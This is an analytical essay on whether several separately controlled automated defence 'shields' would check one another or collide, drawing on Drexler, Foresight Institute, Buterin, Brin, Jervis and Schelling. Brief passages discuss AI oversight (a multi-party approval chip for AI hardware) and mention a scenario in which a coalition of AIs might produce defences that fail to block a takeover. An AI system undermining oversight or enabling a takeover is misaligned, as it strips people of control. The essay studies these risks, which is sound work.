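# Do Separate, Overlapping Defence Systems Check One Another or Collide?

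## Active shields and the problem of who controls them

An active shield is a deployed system that detects attacks and acts to stop them, largely automatically. Shields seem an obvious defence against technologies so cheap and destructive that a handful of people could use them to kill millions, or everyone. But a shield also seems dangerous, because whoever directs it may hold more force than anyone else. Some writers therefore propose several overlapping shields under separate control, so that each can stop the misuse of another. Critics expect such shields to classify one another as threats and fight, as rival armies do.

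### Drexler's shield

The term goes back to a 1986 book on nanotechnology by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The book's anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), uses it for any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". The main threat was the replicator, a machine perhaps as small as a bacterium that builds copies of itself from ordinary materials. Drexler expected replicators to follow from assemblers, molecular devices that would build almost any structure atom by atom. He warned that a tough enough replicator could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. A replicator attack could start from a single speck, without the large amounts of exotic hardware and rare isotopes needed to devastate the Earth with nuclear bombs.

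Sealed laboratories might contain accidents, but Drexler thought that no fixed wall would stop organized malice on a large scale. He thought the defence had to seek out threats, and he modelled it on the immune system, which finds and attacks germs inside the body while they are still multiplying.

In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, Drexler dropped the idea of making goods with tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. That makes an accident less likely but does little to stop someone who wants a replicator as a weapon.

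The book's clearest example of a shield is a missile defence in orbit, which involves no replicators. Drexler imagined devices that would sense that a thousand missiles had gone up, assess that this looked like a first strike, and act by trying to destroy them. If the system fired only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to blockade space by shooting down single rockets. Its builders could also make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would have daily command of it. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives both neighbours some protection without threatening either.

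Computer security has a similar range of defences, from passive barriers to active measures that can amount to attack. A Carnegie Endowment (2018) commentary puts firewalls and encryption at one end and hacking back, which can mean damaging the intruder's own systems, at the other. Software that encrypts stolen files on the thief's computer falls somewhere between them. The US Defense Department's definition of active defence, which MITRE, an American research non-profit, quotes in presenting its own catalogue of techniques, includes "limited offensive action". Drexler wanted active defence without offence, and in Drexler's notes the essential feature of a shield is that it cannot serve as a weapon.

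### Four parts, and the one that is easy to forget

A shield has four parts: sensors, a rule that classifies events as threats or not, a means of acting, and a controller. "Sense, assess, act" covers the first three, but any of the four can go wrong.

Threats are harder to detect here than in nuclear arms control. Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a book chapter from the organization Drexler started in the 1980s, points out that nuclear weapons leave large physical traces and that ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium. Dangerous biology or nanotechnology would happen at the scale of molecules, in small laboratories, on general-purpose equipment. A rule also relies on the sensors for its evidence, and somebody may have tampered with them.

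The classifying rule can miss a real threat, or it can raise a false alarm and act against something harmless. With the same sensors, a rule that misses fewer threats will usually raise more false alarms. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in an essay for Wired (2000), considered false alarms reason enough to reject a shield against replicators. He wrote that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere it guarded. The essay doesn't argue for why prevention would be impossible, but the failure is a real possibility for any system that acts without first getting approval.

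Even honest people will not always agree on what the rule should be. In its chapter, Foresight Institute borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that brings disaster. It adds that some balls will look grey to one person and silver to another.

Marlow (2001), in *Re*, a post to a futurist mailing list, argued that the concept of a shield is useless unless its weapons are superior to all others. Drexler never put it that way, but he did write of giving the defending force "overwhelming strength", so Marlow's inference seems fair.

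Even with the generals out of daily command, the shield still has a controller, meaning the person, state or organization that can direct it or change its rules. Somebody wrote the rule about massive flights of missiles, and somebody will have to update it when missiles change. Power passes from the officer who gives the order to fire to whoever can edit the rule. Drexler lists control first among the basic issues common to all active shields.

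Automation also removes a safeguard. Foresight Institute observes that human enforcers can refuse an illegitimate order, while machines will carry it out unless somebody builds in a way to refuse, which takes longer than leaving it out. Capture, in which someone takes control of a shield and uses it for aggression or domination, is therefore worse than the capture of an army of the same strength.

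### Too little power and too much

Without a shield, the danger is that fewer and fewer people can cause more and more destruction, which Foresight Institute calls "small kills all". The nearest examples come from biology. In 2011 two laboratories identified a variant of avian influenza that could pass through the air between ferrets. In 2015 a US military site at Dugway sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states instead of inactivated ones. Nobody meant harm in either case, but the chapter warns about people who do.

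A single authority with enough surveillance and force to stop every such person could also rule everyone else. Foresight Institute gives two reasons to expect that power to be misused. People will compete for it, and not all of them will have good intentions. Decent people who do gain it become targets for extortion and takeover. The chapter expresses a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover.

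Joy proposed relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies, partly because building the defence might create the next weapon. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would yield far more terrible weapons. Drexler had already rejected relinquishment, arguing that modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no natural place to draw a line, and that a ban that bound only the democracies would give the lead to somebody worse.

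Drexler expected a "concentration of power greater than any in history" and called for checks and balances, with purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. These checks would apply mostly to the institutions that build and run the shield. Drexler did not propose rival shields and had little faith in a balance between rival powers, because with fast replicators or advanced AI, falling even a day behind could be fatal.

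Drexler's argument that a shield would work also depends on one power being far ahead. He wrote that an arms race between powers with replicating assemblers would be hard to predict, but that the leading power would probably gain an overwhelming advantage before such a race began and could use it to keep others from catching up. The shield, like a police force, would then face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. Its designers would also have had a head start, since one year of automated engineering at a million times human speed would yield a million years' worth of human design work.

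Several shields under separate control give up part of this advantage. If one turns on the others, they face an opponent with comparable machines and perhaps a whole state behind it. This is close to the contest whose outcome Drexler found hard to predict. Dividing control to guard against capture therefore weakens the defence, apart from any risk that the shields will fight by mistake. Marlow considered the choice in 2001 and left it open, writing that several AIs in charge of the shields "might be a safer bet—and might not be".

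### Overlap, control and design

Talk of "several shields" runs together three properties that can come apart.

Overlap means that two or more shields can detect and act on the same events in the same place. Three countries that each guard only their own territory have three shields that do not overlap. If one government turns its shield on its own people, the other two governments may watch but cannot act there.

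Independent control means that no one person or body can direct more than one of the shields. Three overlapping systems run by a single government's army, navy and air force would not meet this condition, because whoever captured that government could well control all three.

Shields are independently designed if they do not share parts or assumptions that could make them all wrong at once. Even rival states' shields might fail this test, because three rivals might buy the same sensors from one manufacturer or train their classifiers on the same data. Drexler illustrates the value of independence with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge lasts around ten years, and with ten it lasts over ten million years. But the calculation holds only if the cables break for unrelated reasons, and a dozen spare parts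 do no good if they share a fatal design error. To connect two islands reliably, Drexler would build two well-separated bridges of different designs, then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports.

### Three shields and one night

No active shield of this kind exists, and what is usually called nanotechnology would not supply one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami do not allow the programmable manufacture of large structures. Some components are more developed, and Foresight Institute cites a 2020 drone strike in Libya with no human in the loop. But nobody has tested several complete shields together over one territory.

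The evidence has to come from theory and from analogues such as air-defence networks, rival armed forces within one state, and collision-warning equipment on airliners. Each analogue is imperfect; soldiers can refuse orders, for instance, and the warning equipment normally leaves the flying to the pilots. An invented case helps to distinguish the possibilities.

In a hypothetical case, three shields, A, B and C, cover the same stretch of coast, which includes a port city. A large state controls A, a rival state controls B, and an alliance of smaller countries controls C. Each shield has radar, air samplers, a classifying rule and a fleet of interceptor drones. Each can monitor and reach the whole coast, including the other two fleets.

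One night two thousand small drones lift off from a warehouse and head for the city, trailing a fine mist. Nobody has filed a flight plan. A pest-control firm may have forgotten to, or someone may be releasing an engineered pathogen. The air samplers need an hour to identify the mist, but the drones will reach the first houses in ten minutes.

The hoped-for outcome is a **check**, in which one shield deters or stops the misuse of another. Suppose someone has captured A, wants control of the city, and uses the mist as a pretext. A's interceptors fly through the swarm and on toward the power station and the government offices. The rules of B and C classify this as an attack, so their interceptors bring A's down. Alternatively, the person who captured A foresees this response and never orders the launch. Deterrence of this kind may be the more valuable check, but it leaves no incident to count.

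Now suppose that nobody has captured anything and the mist is insecticide. A's rule classifies the swarm as an attack, and A launches in good faith. B's rule classifies the mist as harmless, so B detects a large armed launch over a shared city for no evident reason, and shoots. A's rule classifies the shooting as a second attack. C jams both fleets' radio links to calm the situation, and interceptors fall on the port. This is a **collision**: the shields harm or obstruct one another although no controller intends aggression. As in the check, B sees A's interceptors and shoots them down. Overlap and independent control make both outcomes possible. The two cases differ in what A is actually doing, and B has only a few minutes to find out.

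This kind of trouble can start well before that night, because each controller may add interceptors for its own safety and so make the other two less safe. Strategists call this the security dilemma.

**Collusion** is an agreement between controllers to abuse their shields together or to tolerate each other's abuse. Suppose A's controller offers B's controller a share of the port. B's controller accepts and changes B's rule to list A's interceptors as friendly. The two fleets then take the city together, while C's fleet stays on the ground because it is outnumbered. All three shields still overlap, and formally they still have three separate controllers.

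In the last case the mist does carry a pathogen, and nobody launches. All three rules rely on the same library of known aerosols, which doesn't include this one, so all three classify the swarm as pest control. The shields **fail together** in a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or misleads several safeguards at once. The shared error could just as easily have led all three fleets to fire on a careless contractor above a city. Independent design is the natural remedy, but rules with different origins will classify doubtful events differently more often. The collision over the port began when A's and B's rules did this with a cloud of insecticide.

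## The case for several shields that distrust one another

Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson propose a "mutually suspicious system of active shields" in the chapter on physical threats in their book *Gaming the Future*. Each shield would monitor the others as well as the public, and if one became aggressive, the rest would combine to stop it.

The three authors write that people should be aghast at surveillance and robot enforcers and fight both where they can. But they expect both to arrive anyway, because sensors keep getting cheaper and robots cost less than human enforcers. If they are right, the choice is between shields that check one another and a shield that nobody checks. Showing that several shields might collide is therefore not enough to defeat the proposal. A critic also has to show that collisions are worse than unchecked power, or that people can still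 prevent automated enforcement.

### From capture to rivals

The argument starts from the claim that power attracts people who want to capture it, and Foresight Institute uses Google to show that good intentions are a weak defence. Google's employees shared a sense that they would not do evil, yet the company gathered an enormous amount of readable email in one place, and several attempts to encrypt Gmail failed. A foreign state hacked the company, and the US government demanded customers' information through national security letters. The example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, since a thief can copy email without the owner noticing, while the theft of a drone fleet is hard to miss. But a quiet change to a shield's classifying rule might go unnoticed for as long as a theft of email.

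The second premise is that any controller can be corrupted, however good the laws around it. Congress passed laws to restrain the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, and a special court reviewed its requests for information but approved almost all of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove much, because an agency might bring only strong requests, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked also showed that the NSA had little self-restraint. The argument needs only a weak version of this premise, because a shield is supposed to last indefinitely and even a small yearly chance of corruption adds up.

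The economist Robin Hanson applies the same reasoning to a world government, which would be a single point of failure because it could destroy civilization if it destroyed itself. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs a thousand good months in a row. If a world government destroyed itself at about the rate at which individual people do, roughly 13 in 100,000 a year, it would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

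One can object that governments don't have moods like this, since many people have to agree before a state does anything drastic. War between states is also a much more familiar cause of mass death than a state's suicide. And Hanson's argument favours several shields only if the others can stop any one of them before it does irreparable harm. Other powers can take over a collapsed power's place and resources only if they survive its collapse. If each of three powers could destroy everyone, and each did so at the rate above, the chance of surviving ten thousand years would fall from 26% to about 2%.

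A single ruler might also last too long. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states depend on finding committed successors. As long as freer rivals exist, he wrote, such a state has to expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would not have this problem, and Caplan called movement toward one the great political danger. But much of this pressure comes from the rivals existing and being richer, and for that they don't need to be able to shoot down each other's forces.

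Duettmann, Miller and Peterson conclude that safety needs rivals able to resist. But the rivals can be captured too. Suppose any controller has a 10% chance of capture in a given decade, and that captures are independent. With one shield, there is a 10% chance of a captured shield that nobody can oppose. With three, there is a 24% chance that exactly one is captured and the other two have to deal with it, and a nearly 3% chance that two or more are captured. This exchange looks good if the other two would reliably stop a single captured shield without wrecking what they protect, but much worse if they would hesitate or lose.

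### Encryption, public rules and a joint launch

The design begins with monitoring. A shield needs sensors nearly everywhere, possibly even in homes, to notice someone making a pathogen in a small laboratory. A controller who could read all that data would already have much of a tyrant's power. Foresight Institute therefore wants the sensors to encrypt their data and the system to reveal only what meets criteria the parties agreed on beforehand. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives in a bag and nothing else about its contents.

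Some of the techniques already exist. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and some facial recognition systems use it to report only whether a suspect's face appears in an image. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, so A might use one to show B that it had followed the agreed criteria without handing over the underlying data.

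The political record is less encouraging. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, built a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt data about a person only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to serious crime. According to Peterson, Miller and Duettmann in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, the programme ended just before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it.

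Mutual suspicion also works less well against spying than against violence. B and C can see A's drones attack someone, but if A's operators secretly read data about B's citizens, there may be nothing for an outside sensor to detect. Foresight Institute acknowledges that catching this would take internal inspection. A would have to convince B's inspectors that nobody inside was leaking the data, without letting the inspectors see it.

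The rules of enforcement would be open source, so anyone could read the code that decides when a shield acts. The parties would agree on the rules, then simulate and test them before deployment. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. The United States offered other nuclear powers its inventions against rogue launches, because everyone is safer if any one power can prevent a false launch. Public code would also reduce guesswork between rivals, who usually have to infer each other's intentions. If B can read A's rules, B can work out what A's shield is able to decide.

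The chapter's closest existing model is Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers keep and check copies of the same record, so no corrupt participant can rewrite it alone. The comparison helps with the rules but not with the weapons. When one computer reports a false balance, the others ignore it and carry on almost unaffected, but nobody can ignore an armed interceptor over a port. Publishing the interceptor's code also doesn't prove that the interceptor is running it.

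The chapter's proposal for existing machines is more modest. Every automated system that can kill would carry a black-box recorder, and the footage would become public, at first after perhaps twenty years and later after a shorter delay. This would make abuse harder to hide and might deter some of it, but twenty years is a long delay when the public needs to know who started a fight.

Next, all parties would deploy their shields at the same time. If A went first, it would have unchecked power for a while, which the design is meant to prevent. Peterson and colleagues add that a joint launch requires the least trust in any one institution. They think there could be time to prepare for it, because engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it.

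Once the shields are running, they monitor each other, and if one uses force illegitimately, the others combine their strength to shut it down. Foresight Institute suggests mutual defence pacts as a model and mentions the nuclear sharing arrangement that includes Turkey, Germany and Italy. That arrangement seems a poor fit because its weapons belong to the United States, whereas the point of having several shields is that they are controlled separately.

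Peterson and colleagues write that the complete system would hold an "effective monopoly of force" and take immediate physical action against malfunctioning watchers. The plan therefore creates something like a world authority, but splits it among parties who can together overpower any one of them. The word "malfunctioning" also matters, because on the night of the insecticide A looked to B like a malfunctioning watcher, and B followed the design.

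### How strong the others must be

The plan fails if the others can't win. Foresight Institute writes that they must be able to "gather enough force to counter" a shield that goes rogue. This containment condition can take the form of an inequality. For shield A, it is

strength of A < usable strength of B + usable strength of C,

and the same must hold for B and for C, each against the other two. Usable strength means what a shield can and will bring to the right place in time.

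Suppose that A has 500 interceptors, B has 350 and C has 300, all equally good and all usable.

| Shield | Its interceptors | The other two combined | Can the others contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 650 | Yes |
| B | 350 | 800 | Yes |
| C | 300 | 850 | Yes |

When every interceptor is usable, the condition is that each shield has less than half of the total. A can break it by adding 150 interceptors, but the condition can also fail without anyone buying anything. When the drones flew over the coast, the shields had ten minutes to respond. If the alliance that controls C needs an hour to consult its members, C's usable strength that night is zero, and B has 350 interceptors against A's 500. Counting interceptors can't show whether the alliance would want to help, which is a question about how coalitions form.

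Two shields can never satisfy the condition, because each would have to be weaker than the other. It takes at least three, and the condition fails again once two of them destroy the third. Even if B and C destroy A without losing any interceptors, C's 300 are too few to contain B's 350. Somebody would have to build a new third shield quickly, and B's operators might have reasons to delay it.

The drawback of containment is that B and C can also destroy A when A has done nothing wrong. The condition requires each shield to lose to the others combined, regardless of guilt. B and C's 650 interceptors beat A's 500 if someone has captured A, but also if B and C have misread what A is doing, or if they simply want the port.

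Adding shields doesn't remove this drawback. With ten shields of 100 interceptors each, each shield faces the other 900, whether it is rogue or innocent. The larger number does improve protection against collusion, because six of the ten must act together to outnumber the rest, while any two of the original three are enough.

An advantage for defenders would help more. Suppose one defending interceptor is worth two attacking ones. If A attacks, its 500 interceptors face the equivalent of 1,300. If B and C attack A at its bases without cause, their 650 face the equivalent of 1,000, and A survives. The others can then defeat A's aggression but can't destroy A for no reason. However, they also can't pursue a guilty A to its bases and shut it down, as the proposal requires. It is also unclear who counts as the defender over a coast that all three fleets patrol.

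### Rivals without interceptors

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, builds a political programme around this advantage. He calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not give central authorities more power. He thinks the two aims belong together. Free societies do best where defence is easy, while easy attack tends to lead to a war of all against all and then to rule by the strongest. A central protector would not solve this, he argues, because the centre is often a source of risk itself. His examples come from Covid, and include the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

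To illustrate the alternative, Buterin imagines a new pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the virus, and buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Together with the filtering, that is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

In the updated *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) links the shield proposal to the community around Buterin's ideas, and both clearly distrust central protectors. But Buterin wants to spread defensive tools among everyone, whereas the shield proposal gives heavy weapons to a few controllers who must be able to overpower one another. An air filter needs no containment condition, because its owner can't use it to attack the neighbours. However, the tools in the 2042 story work against a disease that gives people time to put on masks. They would do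 little against armed drones ten minutes from a city, or a missile.

Buterin also proposes a more forceful measure for dangerous AI. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military, all sign an approval every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This scheme also has three separate controllers, but each holds only a veto, not a weapon. Someone who captured one of the bodies could stop the machines, which would be expensive, but could not keep them running without approval from both of the others.

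Buterin argued against a single shield again in late 2026, this time one controlled by a company, in reply to the writer Scott Alexander. They disagreed about "Plan C", in which AI laboratories that care about safety would seek a lead over less trusted rivals and push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his objection that the plan could breed mistrust among the safety-minded laboratories themselves. In a follow-up essay, which EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes, he argued that safety should not depend on one laboratory holding a decisive lead, and favoured distributed defences and international oversight.

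Spreading the defences may not spread control over how they work. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rise of superintelligent AI. In that scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition and also develop the defensive technology. They could fail to produce a defence that would block a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. The critic concludes that Buterin's picture needs a world with many more independent powers. Separately controlled shields have the same weakness if their controllers all rely on one designer.

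David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, wants rivals to expose one another, which he calls reciprocal accountability. In the opening essay of Brin, Hanson and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), he suggests rewarding AIs with electricity and memory for pointing out each other's faults, including those humans would miss. He compares this to how people already set lawyers against each other. Brin (2026) goes further and calls reciprocal competition really the only method that ever tamed human predators.

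The reasoning behind it is that people can't see their own delusions but are good at seeing other people's. According to IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, markets, democracy, science and courts all use this by letting competitors criticize one another until many of the errors come out. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a diversity of types, designs and minds among the competitors. This is close to the requirement that shields be designed independently, and the reason is similar, since a critic who shares your blind spot won't find it.

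Brin also disagrees with Duettmann, Miller and Peterson about secrecy. He would counter surveillance from above with sousveillance, or watching from below, in which everyone can see everything that happens in public, including what the watchers do. The other three prefer encryption because full openness would destroy privacy and give whoever could best afford to analyse all that information power over the rest.

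The larger difference comes after somebody detects an abuse. Brin's rivals make accusations, and someone else usually decides whether they are right. A judge can acquit a person whom a lawyer wrongly accuses, but if B shoots down A's fleet by mistake, B can't undo the damage. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes a passage in which powerful minds contend "politely, and under civil rules". In human societies a state enforces such rules, but no one enforces them for the shields. Unless parties who don't trust one another can make an agreement that holds without an enforcer, the shields would need an authority strong enough to impose rules on all three, and that authority would be the single ruler that the proposal is meant to avoid.

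### What the proposal leaves unsolved

Several shields would reduce the danger from any one controller, but the controllers together would still hold overwhelming force over everyone else, so Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's fear of a permanent military takeover still applies. In their Foresight Institute chapter, they reply that the attempt could go very badly, but that civilization will too if nobody tries, because the alternative is a system without even minimal internal controls. That is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that automated enforcement is coming. To anyone who thinks states might still refuse it, building several shields seems likely to ensure that it happens.

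They don't promise that the balance would last, either. The order that European powers established in the 1648 Peace of Westphalia lasted for centuries and then collapsed. The chapter describes the American division of powers as a success despite its faults, and aims to keep the world free of dictatorship until much greater intelligences can take over part of the balancing. This is a reasonable standard for a constitution. But the European powers fought many wars while their balance lasted, and it is far from clear that anyone would survive a war between shields.

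The greatest difficulty may come before the shields exist. Suppose A, B and C have finished the joint design and are each a year away from building it. Whoever deploys first might stop the others from ever deploying. None of them wants a war, but each has reason to strike first for fear that another will. This is first-strike instability, and the strategist Thomas Schelling analysed the same fear in the context of surprise attack. Foresight Institute's chapter says, "We have no simple answer to this problem." It adds that a single world shield would not avoid the problem, because states that saw one coming might attack to prevent it.

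Designing the shields in advance makes the problem worse because it gives every party tested plans, so a party that decides to cheat can build a working shield sooner. A joint launch would also require the United States and China to give up considerable military power. Any state that could deploy a monitoring system with safeguards could deploy an equally powerful one without them, much as the NSA did after ThinThread. Peterson and colleagues judged that a safety effort was unlikely to use the time between design and construction successfully.

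## The case that each shield will treat the others as threats

B and C could destroy A even when A has done nothing wrong, so A's controller would be careless not to plan for being attacked. All three controllers may make such plans, and each controller's plan may look to the other two like preparation for an attack.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), which describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can start even if no group wants to conquer another.

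The historian Herbert Butterfield described something very similar at about the same time, but emphasised what people fail to imagine. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful, so they find it hard to believe that anyone is really afraid of them. Butterfield considered this the "irreducible dilemma", as Booth and Wheeler (2008) recount in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*. He saw no prospect of leaders overcoming it. Herz was more hopeful and thought adversaries could come to understand each other, according to Nicholas Wheeler in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*.

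In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why the security dilemma is severe in some cases and mild in others. People within a country can often protect themselves without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets, and only criminals have reason to object. States have fewer such measures. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but thinks the British often overlooked how vulnerable German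 trade and colonies were to the British navy.

Jervis called the resulting escalation the spiral model. He contrasted it with a deterrence model, in which the other side really is aggressive and concessions only encourage it. In H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis*, Booth and Wheeler explain that a government must work out which situation it is in before choosing a response. Reassurance may calm a frightened rival, but an ambitious one will exploit it.

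### How a check becomes a threat

In the earlier example, A had 500 interceptors, B had 350 and C had 300, so B and C together outnumbered A by 650 to 500. A can use radar to count their interceptors and follow their drills, but not to tell whether the interceptors are there to stop a rogue or to take the port. The equipment might look the same in either case, though how well observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones depends on the technology.

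Knowing B's intentions today wouldn't settle the matter either. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors or even their own future selves. A shield could also be captured, so an honest controller might suddenly lose control of B.

A therefore buys 160 more interceptors. With 660, it is safe from B and C combined, and for the same reason they can no longer contain it. B and C then add 80 each, which gives them 810 together. A's planners now see two neighbours arming at once and can reasonably ask for more interceptors. The three controllers have bought 320 interceptors in total, and no controller is safer than before.

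The containment condition, which requires every shield to be weaker than the others combined, makes this problem worse than it is for most states. Jervis argues that states can all feel secure at once only if each expects to have allies and to face few attackers, because it is almost impossible for every state to hold off several neighbours alone. He calls the security dilemma insoluble when each state fears that many others would join in attacking it. The containment condition gives every controller grounds for that fear. This may be the most serious objection to the design, because removing the vulnerability would also remove the check.

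The design's supporters can reply that the others would attack a shield only if it had done something wrong. Jervis accepts that a state can be relaxed about other states' weapons if it believes in a working system of collective security. But A's controller would have to keep believing in that system through every ambiguous incident, and after one wrongful attack all three controllers would probably stop believing in it.

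Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation, about what another party's weapons and movements mean, and a dilemma of response, about what to do. A government can sometimes watch and negotiate for months before it settles on an interpretation, but the rule over the port has to settle both the interpretation and the response in ten minutes.

### Objection as evidence of guilt

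Governments often misjudge how others see them, and Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A government doesn't realize that the weapons it bought for defence may frighten its neighbours. And because it assumes its neighbours know it is peaceful, it concludes that any neighbour that arms in reply must be planning aggression.

His example comes from the US Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949. Senator Tom Connally asked whether a nation that wasn't planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that it had none, and said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

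On this reasoning, the Soviet Union would object only if it planned aggression. But a law against burglary doesn't arm householders, and the alliance had forces that a Soviet government could have feared even if it had no plans to attack anyone. It might therefore have objected whether or not it had such plans. American opinion later changed. By the mid-1970s, Jervis reports, 36% of military officers thought that Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

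An automated threat rule could make the same mistake if it had no input for A's own deployments. Suppose A's engineers base the rule on years of quiet days, when a peaceful B sends extra interceptors to the coast 10% of the time and a B preparing to attack would do so 90% of the time. The rule starts from a 5% chance that B is hostile. One morning A moves a hundred interceptors forward for an exercise, and B moves sixty in reply. The rule applies the figures for quiet days and raises the chance that B is hostile to 32%.

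Those figures no longer apply, because A's exercise gave a peaceful B a reason to move. If a peaceful but frightened B would also send interceptors 90% of the time, A learns nothing from the movement and should keep its estimate at 5%. Charles Glaser makes the general point in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that a government makes a logical error if it becomes more suspicious because of a rival's forces when those forces carry no information about the rival's motives.

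Engineers could fix this by giving the rule a record of A's own movements and an estimate of how a peaceful neighbour would react to each. Automation might help here, because adding an input to a program is easier than changing a senator's mind. But the estimates could be wrong, and someone who had captured B could use one of A's exercises as cover. The rule could then miss a real threat, as British leaders did in the 1930s. Jervis writes that they were inclined to think Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

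### When it pays to strike first

Controllers who understand this may still have a reason to shoot first. Schelling explains why in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either belief gives the burglar a reason to fire.

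Suppose that B's controller faces the following costs.

| | A would have held back | A would have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 0 | 100 |
| B strikes first | 10 | 10 |

If the chance that A will attack is *p*, B's expected loss is 100*p* if it holds back and 10 if it strikes first, so B does better to strike once *p* is above 10%. Schelling's general formula gives the same threshold. The critical odds of an attack are the loss from striking by mistake, 10, divided by the extra loss from waiting by mistake, 90. These are odds of one to nine, or a 10% chance.

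If B's estimates are accurate and it strikes when they are just above this 10% threshold, A will be innocent about nine times in ten.

A's controller can make the same calculation about B. Schelling found that fear doesn't build up gradually through rounds of "they think that we think" between two calculating players who know each other's reliability. Suppose that each shield has an 8% chance of attacking without good reason, through error or capture, and that both controllers know it. Waiting has an expected loss of 8, which is less than 10, so both wait, and each knows that the other will. The chance that at least one of them attacks anyway is about 15%.

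Now suppose that A's unreliability rises by four points to 12%, perhaps because its operators have been careless with their access codes. B should now strike, which makes war certain. A's controller can work out that B will attack, so A should strike too, even though B is as reliable as before.

Real controllers wouldn't know these figures exactly, and that uncertainty can be enough to start a fight. Suppose A is back at 8%, but B's controller also sees a 5% chance that A wrongly believes B is above the threshold and would therefore strike in supposed self-defence. The two dangers together come to 12.6%, so B strikes, although neither shield was unreliable enough to justify an attack.

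Schelling thought that rivals would have trouble agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive, because neither could see what evidence the other needed before acting. The proposal's public rules would help, but a known threshold would also help anyone who wants two shields to fight, because they would only have to make an attack look 10% likely. A few drones from an unmarked warehouse might be enough to do that. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with examining how a third party might provoke a war through an act whose author is unclear.

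Fears do grow step by step if the controllers respond to danger by making their sensors more sensitive, because this causes more false alarms, and each one may start an attack on the other side. Suppose each shield starts with a 6% chance of attacking by mistake, and its engineers accept another half point of false-alarm risk for every point of danger it faces from the other. Each side's risk of a mistaken attack rises to 9% and then to 10.5%, at which point both should strike. If they had started at 4%, the risk would have risen to 6%, 7% and 7.5%, and never passed 8%. Small differences in reliability can therefore determine whether the risk levels off before either side should strike.

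Overlapping shields are much like Schelling's two armed watchmen patrolling the same building. Each watchman might shoot the other in the dark, and both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to fire. But burglars may also be in the building, so each has a reason not to be too slow. The shields have the same problem, because their controllers built them to stop sudden attacks by outsiders.

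### Ten minutes or an hour

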